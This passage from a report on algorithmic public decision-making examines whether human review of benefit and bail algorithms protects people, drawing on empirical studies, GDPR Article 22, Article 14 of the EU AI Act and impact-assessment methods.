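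Checking the calibration of the scores might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the machine refuses everyone it scores as 40% likely to be eligible. If 800 majority claimants and 325 minority claimants receive that score, and 40% of both the 800 and the 325 are eligible, the machine wrongly refuses 320 majority claimants and 130 minority claimants. The score is equally accurate for both groups, but a much larger share of the minority receives it, perhaps because more of them do casual work that leaves gaps in their income records.

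In law, the unequal refusal rate is discrimination unless the agency has an objective and reasonable justification. Sparing 270 families a wrongful refusal is a serious reason to use the machine, and rejecting it would mean continuing to refuse 720 eligible people. But a minority claimant who has wrongly lost her rent money is no better off because another family received theirs. The agency would also have to show that it could not get most of the benefit in a less unequal way.

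It probably could. Using the machine for the majority and officials for the minority would cut wrongful refusals to 400, but it would mean sorting people by ethnicity, which is hard to justify. A better option is to let the machine grant the clear claims and send all 1,125 doubtful ones to officials, regardless of the claimant's ethnicity. Even if officials wrongly refused 30% of the 450 eligible people among them, wrongful refusals would fall to 135, with 96 in the majority (1.2%) and 39 in the minority (3.9%).

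The minority would still fare worse than the majority, so the agency would have reason to look for better income records. But both groups would fare much better than when officials decided everything, and a court would find that easier to accept than a gain for one group that harmed the other. The result depends on officials examining the doubtful claims themselves. If they simply follow the machine's low scores, wrongful refusals go back to 450.

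## Does a human in the loop protect the people affected?

Sending doubtful claims to officials helps only if the officials disagree with the machine when it is wrong. Much of the law also depends on human reviewers doing this. The prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, and the Court of Justice upheld the automated screening of airline passengers on condition that a person reviews every match. Researchers have tested whether volunteers, professionals and judges do correct the machine's errors, and the results only partly support the assumption that they do.

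### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's output, and seven require the human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require, and that requiring it can do harm by making faulty systems look safe enough to use.

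Automation bias is the best-known reason to expect oversight to fail. An official would show it by signing the tenant's refusal even though payslips on the desk prove the software wrong. It also covers missing a problem because the system gave no warning. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. He also cites a study in which London police judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

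But Green also cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often override an algorithm that recommends release, and that they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green's criticism is therefore broader than automation bias. People are poor at telling which recommendations are wrong, so they accept some bad advice and reject some good advice.

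Green's claim that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable rests partly on a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and letting it do so raises the same worries about accuracy and due process that led the court to insist on discretion.

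### Knowing that a system is biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The human resources staff were hiring people to add up numbers, and the bankers were lending money to people who could decide how much to pay back. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or played the lending game, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

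About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

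Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals followed the biased system as often as the fair one, 55% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so they do not seem to have deferred much to either system. Yet the bias still affected their decisions. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the biased one, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

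For example, if a system recommends the man in each of 10,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and employers follow its advice 55% of the time, 5,500 men and 4,500 women get the jobs. Men get 1,000 more jobs than women even though the employers rejected the advice 4,500 times.

The participants also had little reason to reject the advice. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it, whichever system they had. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. An employer who wants reviewers to correct discrimination may therefore have to tell them it is part of their job.

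The experiment's task, choosing between two columns of attributes on a screen, is much simpler than recruiting someone, and a real recruiter can telephone an applicant. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring are still scarce. But the experiment does show that an explicit warning and a free choice are not enough to protect the people affected.

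### Believing the advice one expected

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms because they often rejected advice that would have benefited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for automation bias and did not find it. They showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

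Another experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An official who already expects people from the tenant's neighbourhood to cheat may accept a false fraud score about her but question the same score about someone else. Human review would then fail most often for the people discrimination law is meant to protect.

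The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues supports part of this. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced whom they chose as much with an AI system as without one, even when the system was fair.

Deference to advice also predates AI. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 1975 study of American bail hearings. The judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

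### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments with different tasks and systems. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

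Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the figures, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. If results follow a bell curve, this second gap means that the better performer's average result beats about 64% of the results of people working with AI.

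On these figures, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, which is the relevant comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system. A legislature considering a requirement that a human check an AI system needs to know whether the check improves on the AI alone. On average, it seems not to when the AI alone performs better than the human alone.

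Green calls the underlying problem a mismatch. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The table shows what can result, assuming a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from each of two machines, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overturns 4% of the right ones.

| Accuracy of the machine | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | New errors added | Wrong after review |
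|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the errors of the weaker machine but adds to those of the better one. As an agency improves its software, the old form of review may therefore start to do more harm than good, at least if all errors count equally. A reviewer who is only allowed to turn refusals into approvals cannot add wrongful refusals, but may add some undeserved payments.

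The averages should not decide any particular case, because they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, and many of the tasks have little in common with checking a benefits file. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the comparisons include the AI working alone, and just 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though these comparisons cannot show that the division of labour was the cause. They also found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. This seems to conflict with experiments that Green cites, in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. Both findings could be right if explanations make people rely on the machine more, since that would help when the machine is usually right and hurt in the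 cases where it is wrong.

### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Few experiments involve decisions that affect real people. One exception is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare a judge's decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. A simple scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, used the defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they would miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected portion of the 1,891 cases.

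The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge could not see it, and in 24.5% when the judge could. Seeing the recommendation therefore led the judge to agree with it in only about one extra case in eighteen. Where the two disagreed, the recommendation was harsher about 70% of the time.

To find out whether the judge's decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation helps because it should put about the same number of harmless defendants in each group. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge releases 750 defendants on a signature bond in both. Without the score, 600 of the 750 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With it, the figures are 630 and 120, so the judge makes 30 fewer observable mistakes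 of leniency. Since 30 more harmless defendants are released, about 30 fewer must be given cash bail. The judge therefore makes about 60 fewer mistakes with the score, although the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown.

In the real trial, the judge's error rate was about the same with the score as without it. Following the recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, particularly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. The researchers also tested a language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge too, although a 2024 test is weak evidence about current models.

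In Dane County, a judge who could ignore the score protected defendants better than the score alone would have. But defendants would have done about as well if the county had never introduced the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied one county and one simple formula, so a better algorithm might have given the opposite result.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and others that judges do not rely too much on algorithms. In Virginia, the influence of recommendations on sentencing even declined over time. This is a fair reply to the fear that judges will simply approve whatever an algorithm recommends, though whether they are right when they depart from it is a separate question.

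### When judges overrule the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic US city where bail judges often override a risk score. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse just because they released more people.

On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10%, about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

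The best judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and resembled them in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug or alcohol problems and finances, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

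After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other defendants whose recorded risk was low. This finding is especially troubling for human rights because some defendants lost their liberty partly because of what a stranger had done. A right to a human decision would not have helped them, since their cases were already decided by human judges.

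In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge predicted better than the score, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city predicted worse than it. These results are compatible because the value of review depends on who is reviewing what. A law that requires "a human" without saying more therefore leaves most of the outcome to chance.

### Blame and time

An official may also follow a recommendation without believing it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of advice from the effect of information by studying a change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011 the state also recommended against money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

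Decisions without money bail became 50% more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the ratings and now had to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. The effect also appeared for people accused of minor offences who had no recorded risk factors, although the rating can hardly have given judges any new information about them.

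Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge, because some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation if a released person then commits a crime. Albright did not observe the judges' motives, but the pattern fits this explanation better than the idea that judges simply learned something. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) reach a similar idea through a theoretical model in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it carries a penalty.

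This worked in the defendants' favour in Kentucky, but it would work against the tenant. If the official pays her despite a recommendation to refuse and she is found to be ineligible, the official will have to explain why. If the official follows the recommendation and she was eligible, perhaps nobody will notice the mistake, and the official can blame the software in part.

Heavy workloads also encourage officials to agree with the system. An official with two minutes for each file has time to sign a refusal but not to ring an employer about a payslip. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, so agreeing is quicker. It is harder to tell from these studies how much time pressure matters, because neither the trial in Wisconsin nor the experiment in Italy and Germany varied the time people had.

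### Where reviewers do help

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. In airline passenger screening, human reviewers rejected most of the automated matches, probably because an officer can compare a passenger's details with the police record. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

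In both examples, the reviewers probably had something to check the output against. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city also drew on facts that the algorithm lacked. An official can catch the mistake in the tenant's file if it contains her payslips and the official has time to read them. But the same official would struggle to tell whether a fraud score of 62 should have been 48, because nothing in the file shows what the right score would be.

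In a study of credit lending, researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. This supports sending only the doubtful claims to officials, who would then have more time for each.

Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. An official who has already read the payslips and written "eligible" will at least notice if the algorithm's suggestion is different.

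Practice alone may not teach people to disregard poor recommendations. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they never found out whether their own choices or the machine's had been right, and officials who refuse benefits often don't find out either.

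### Who should have to prove that review works?

Green wants governments to stop assuming that human oversight of algorithms works, but he does not want them to drop it and let algorithms run alone. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written justification showing that the use does not cross a "red line", that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. Police facial recognition is an example of a use that crosses a red line, and Green would ban it however accurate it became.

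If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would have to show that they improve the results. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, then testing the officials who will use the system, and monitoring them once it is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

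Walter (2023) similarly concluded, in a policy brief on the EU's then-proposed AI Act, that lawmakers should not rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm. The housing agency could run a simple test by slipping 100 files with known mistakes into the officials' normal work and counting how many they correct. If they correct only 15, the agency can no longer present their signatures as protection against errors.

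One difficulty is that the burden of proof falls only on the new system, when the officials who decide claims today never had to pass such a test. Lobel's complaint about one-sided comparisons applies here. If an agency spends two years on experiments while 12,000 people wait for an answer, the delay harms them too. Green replies in part that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its old procedure in other ways. A fairer rule might require the agency to test its existing procedure alongside the new one.

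Average results can also hide large differences between reviewers. A test of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have shown that overrides make decisions worse on average, and a legislature might have abolished overrides as a result. That would have helped most defendants but lost the better decisions made by the best six judges. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every reviewer, and suggest learning from the most skilled while limiting the discretion of the least skilled.

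Public approval is a limited safeguard because a majority may accept a system whose mistakes harm other people. The Dutch parliament had approved the law behind SyRI, a system the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, and a court had to stop it. Green's red lines would prevent some such cases, but only if someone other than the majority can enforce them.

Green also judges oversight mainly by whether it improves decisions, but the tenant has a right to be heard even if hearing her rarely changes the outcome. If officials caught only 15 of the 100 planted mistakes, the agency would need a better way to catch errors, such as checking each recorded salary with the employer before sending a refusal. It would still have to let her explain that the salary in her file belongs to somebody else.

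## What must a human reviewer be able to do?

An official who hears that the salary in the tenant's file belongs to somebody else can help her only if the official has time to check her payslips and the power to reverse the refusal. Lawmakers, regulators and scholars have tried to define how such a reviewer differs from one who merely signs off on decisions, and their tests differ in ways that affect her.

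### The European and British tests

The EU guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR rule out token reviews. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available input and output data, according to a passage quoted by Wagner. Authority is not enough if the reviewer never uses it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) quotes another passage from the guidelines, under which a deployer cannot escape the rule if someone "routinely applies" the machine's output without influencing the result.

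*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended by Britain, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The statute does not define "meaningful", but a minister may define it for particular kinds of case, with Parliament's approval. The minister could use this power to make the test stricter, or to count a two-minute signature as meaningful involvement, which would remove the safeguards that would otherwise apply. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision for law enforcement, uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

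Most of the detail comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should also be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data.

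These criteria apply to every decision. If an official checks 10 of 200 refusals, the other 190 are solely automated. The deployer should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. The final wording may differ, because the draft was open for consultation until 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026).

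Designing a system does not count as involvement, because the designer never sees the individual case. Yet the ICO also thinks that a machine makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A housing agency could argue that its income limit is such a rule. But the tenant is complaining about the income figure in her file, not the limit.

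Most employers described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrated on the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. One vacancy can therefore involve both human and solely automated decisions, and rejected candidates are the least likely to have had a human decide.

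### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the GDPR, the test is whether a human took part in the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires providers to build "high-risk" systems that people can oversee. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

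Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

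Paragraph 4 describes what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

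Paragraph 5 applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the second check where it is badly needed, given how often London police accepted false face matches.

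Article 14 does not require a person to look at each case. An agency could let its software refuse 200 claims a day while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can reverse any refusal or stop the system. That might satisfy Article 14, but every refusal the supervisor did not examine would still be solely automated under the GDPR. Conversely, if an official reads every file carefully but uses software whose scores nobody can interpret, the provider has broken Article 14 even though a human made the decision.

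### Sixteen months' delay

Article 14 was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposal to rewrite Article 22, postponed it. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The adopted text took effect on 27 July (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

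Many systems will have longer to comply. If a company first sold or used a system before the new date, the rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of the same model, so in 2029 an employer could still buy a recruitment program that nobody has adapted to Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the housing agency is already using its software in December 2027, the tenant may have to wait until August 2030.

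The EU's lawmakers justify the delay by pointing out that the technical standards that show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that enforce the Act. They say keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister whose government then chaired the Council, said the deal would reduce companies' recurring administrative costs and provide legal certainty, according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.

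Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of providers of high-risk systems, and criticises the delay for postponing those demands without reducing them.

People affected by these systems have the opposite complaint, that the delay leaves them with less protection. The lawmakers maintain that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection, which may be true of the final requirements but is not true of the months before they apply. Providers also don't need a technical standard to meet some of Article 14, such as letting an official reverse a refusal and explaining what the software cannot detect. The lawmakers could have kept the original date for those parts and postponed only the ones that depended on standards. In the meantime, the tenant can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

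### Seven signs of a rubber stamp

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. In the first five, the reviewer has little time, is poorly qualified for the task, gets little support, lacks relevant information, or has to adapt to a system that should serve them. The sixth is that the reviewer lacks the authority to change decisions or hardly ever changes them. The seventh is heavy legal liability, since a deployer that puts much of the blame on a reviewer with little power may mainly want somebody to blame.

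Facebook's outsourced content moderators show several of these signs. Wagner describes low-paid workers in the Philippines who handle thousands of cases a day and have a few seconds for each, while another algorithm checks their decisions for consistency.

Wagner derived the list from three cases and did not test whether it predicts which reviewers catch errors. The list sets no thresholds, and a low rate of disagreement proves little by itself. But it includes the time available for each case, which the EU guidelines, the ICO's criteria and Article 14 do not mention.

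### Who seems to decide

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate the question of whether a human can influence a particular case from the question of whether a human appears to. They give each combination a name:

| | A human can influence the case | No human can influence the case |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

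A "skeuomorphic" design imitates an older form, as when a phone's camera makes the click of a mechanical shutter. A refusal that software produces and an official signs unread is skeuomorphic because it looks like a human decision. The tenant may write to the official about her circumstances when she should be asking which records the software used. In faux automation, a person makes a decision that appears to come from software, so she may trust it as impartial even if the official who made it was prejudiced.

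Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that either mismatch can injure people's dignity and deny them a meaningful chance to contest the decision. It also harms public debate, because citizens cannot judge whether they want automated benefit decisions if they think officials still make them.

An honest letter would fix the mismatch but not a bad procedure. If the agency admits that nobody read the file, the tenant knows what to contest, but she still has no rent money. *Strange Loops* also defines involvement more loosely than the legal tests do, because it includes an official who can only move a case up or down the queue. Under the EU guidelines, that official would not have enough authority.

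### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have asked more generally when a person controls what a machine does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. Diplomats began using the term the next year in UN talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

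Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to machines. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if the facts that matter were different. Its outcomes must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

If the agency's software ignores every document the tenant uploads, it does not respond to reasons, because even proof that the salary is someone else's would not change the result. Robodebt had the same defect, since its formula produced the same average no matter which fortnights a person had worked. Tracing fails if the official who signs the letters does not understand the software and the engineers who understand it know nothing about housing law.

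On this account, a human in the loop is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. Software that grants claims without human involvement could be under meaningful control if it handled contrary evidence properly and a director understood it and was accountable for it. Its decisions would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so the philosophical test cannot replace the legal one.

It is also unclear whose reasons count. A minister may want savings and an official may want a shorter queue, and software can respond perfectly to either reason while failing the tenant. For a public authority, the reasons that count are probably those the statute makes relevant, such as the tenant's actual income. A private employer often has no such statute. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective.

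### What this means in the office

An agency that wants to meet these tests has to give its officials certain working conditions. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others, and it does not always support the ones the law stresses.

Some evidence supports giving officials the whole file and not only the score. The bail judges who beat the algorithm made better use of information that it lacked, although this is a correlation and those judges may have been better in other ways. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO similarly advised that reviewers tend to rely on a system's output when they have no information beyond what it considered. A recruiter, for example, might assess skills that an application form cannot capture. The extra information has to be independent of the software, such as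 the tenant's own payslips or a telephone call to her.

Experiments cited by Green support asking officials to form a view before they see the score, but none of the legal tests requires this. The agency could hide the word "refuse" until the official has entered a provisional answer. This takes more time, because the official has to assess the claim from scratch, and the experiments do not show how much it would help in a busy benefits office.

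The ICO's guidance and the AI Act both call for training, but automation bias has persisted after training in some studies, and an explicit warning did not stop professionals in Italy and Germany from being influenced by a discriminatory system. Making officials "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act envisages, is therefore unlikely to be enough. Teaching them which mistakes the software makes and how to check for each one seems more useful, but this view rests on reasoning alone. The Digital Omnibus on AI has also weakened a general duty on staff training. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

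An official who cannot reject a recommendation is not making a decision, so a reviewer must have the power to depart from it. That power must also work in practice. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots tried and failed to override the aircraft's software. The case for protecting officials from penalties is less direct. The Kentucky study is consistent with the idea that fear of blame affects decisions, but it did not test what happens when an employer removes the penalty.

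An EU aviation regulation that Wagner cites promotes a "just culture", under which staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence is not tolerated. The agency could follow this model by requiring the same written reasons for agreeing with the software as for overriding it. More overrides would not necessarily mean better decisions, since most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

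Apart from the studies of drivers, the argument for giving reviewers enough time is mostly common sense. The ICO's findings about employers fit the idea that a heavy workload leads to rubber-stamping, but they don't prove it. An agency can find out how much time its officials need by timing some of them as they decide a sample of claims without the software.

If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an official can do 28 in a seven-hour day, so checking 200 proposed refusals a day takes about seven officials instead of one. An agency that will not pay for them can have the software propose fewer refusals, for instance by asking claimants for missing payslips first. If it does neither, it should accept that its refusals are solely automated, which in the EU require a law that permits them.

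## How should an organisation decide whether to delegate a particular task?

An agency should decide who will review refused claims before it buys software to process them, because by the time it has bought the software it will have set the budget and moved the staff. It should also consider each task separately, because software may be suitable for some and not for others. Running a housing benefit, for example, includes collecting records, calculating income, refusing claims, waiving debts and choosing whom to investigate for fraud.

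An organisation can decide by answering six questions drawn from the law and the evidence, preferably in order, because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, using software that is right 99% of the time is still unlawful if no law permits it. The early questions are also quicker to answer. A lawyer may need a week, while a proper trial of the software can take months.

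### Six questions in order

The agency starts with the legal basis. It needs a statute that lets software exercise the power in question, and in the EU a solely automated refusal also needs a law that satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR. A company would usually rely on a contract or consent. Without a legal basis, the agency can ask the legislature for one or use the software only to advise its officials.

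The organisation then asks whether the decision must stay with a human, as Satterthwaite argues court judgments must. It should settle this before it sees any accuracy figures, because few managers will want to argue for keeping a human decision-maker once a supplier has shown that its software makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

The third question is whether the task needs discretion, or facts that the system cannot access. The agency can check this in its old files. If 30 of last month's 200 decisions depended on a telephone call or a home visit, the software could not have made those 30 properly. AI systems can now read a claimant's letter, so the facts most likely to be missing are the ones nobody has written down.

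Next, the agency needs to know whether the software does better than present practice for every group of claimants. It can run the software alongside its officials for a few months without acting on the results, while experienced staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of the claims. The sample must include enough claims from even the smallest group. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of eligible minority claimants and the software 13%. If the agency tests each on 100 claims, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 claims each, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the software does worse for one group, the agency may still be able to let it grant clear claims and send the rest to officials.

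An organisation should compare delegating the task with what it would really do otherwise. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households for cash payments. In rural areas it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach, but the government's alternative of choosing by area would have missed between 55% and 67%. A detailed household survey would have missed about 37%, but it required a national register that Togo did not have.

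The fifth question is whether anyone would notice a mistake and be able to reverse it. The tenant at least knows that the agency has refused her. A job applicant whom software ranks 400th because of a false record will probably never learn of the mistake, and neither will the employer. The agency can pay the tenant her €600 a month late, but it can't give her back a flat she has lost in the meantime. Where mistakes are both hard to notice and hard to reverse, the agency has a strong reason not to let the machine act alone, even if it rarely errs.

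The agency decides only then where to put its staff. Staff could decide every case, handle only refusals or doubtful claims, or hear complaints afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk, with more formal and robust checks where a system could seriously affect people's rights.

If its statute allows, the housing agency could probably let software calculate incomes and grant clear claims. The second question rules out delegating the hardship waiver, so the agency need not test how well software would handle it. Whether to delegate fraud scoring is harder to decide. The law may permit it, but a claimant investigated because of a false score will rarely learn the reason.

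### HUDERIA and the Dutch assessment

Several governments and international bodies have turned questions like these into an impact assessment, a documented study that an organisation makes before it uses a system. The method in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers most of the six questions. A team analyses the risks of the system in its setting, consults the people the system may affect, assesses the possible harm in detail, and plans how to reduce that harm and provide remedies.

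The risk analysis includes questions, called "zero questions", about whether to use AI at all. The team considers whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether there are enough staff and money to control the risks. If the team concludes that the system is incompatible with human rights, it drops the project.

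The team estimates how serious each possible harm is, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far it could be undone, and how likely it is. Both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many count. The team should also consider each group's exposure, meaning the share of its members the system would harm. The Council of Europe gives the example of poor people's exposure to a model that allocates public benefits.

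Consultation should include the people most at risk and least able to influence the design. One practical reason to involve the public, Caputo writes, is that the people affected often have local knowledge that the agency lacks. For example, a tenants' association might point out that casual workers get their payslips weeks late, so software that checks income on the first of the month will often find none.

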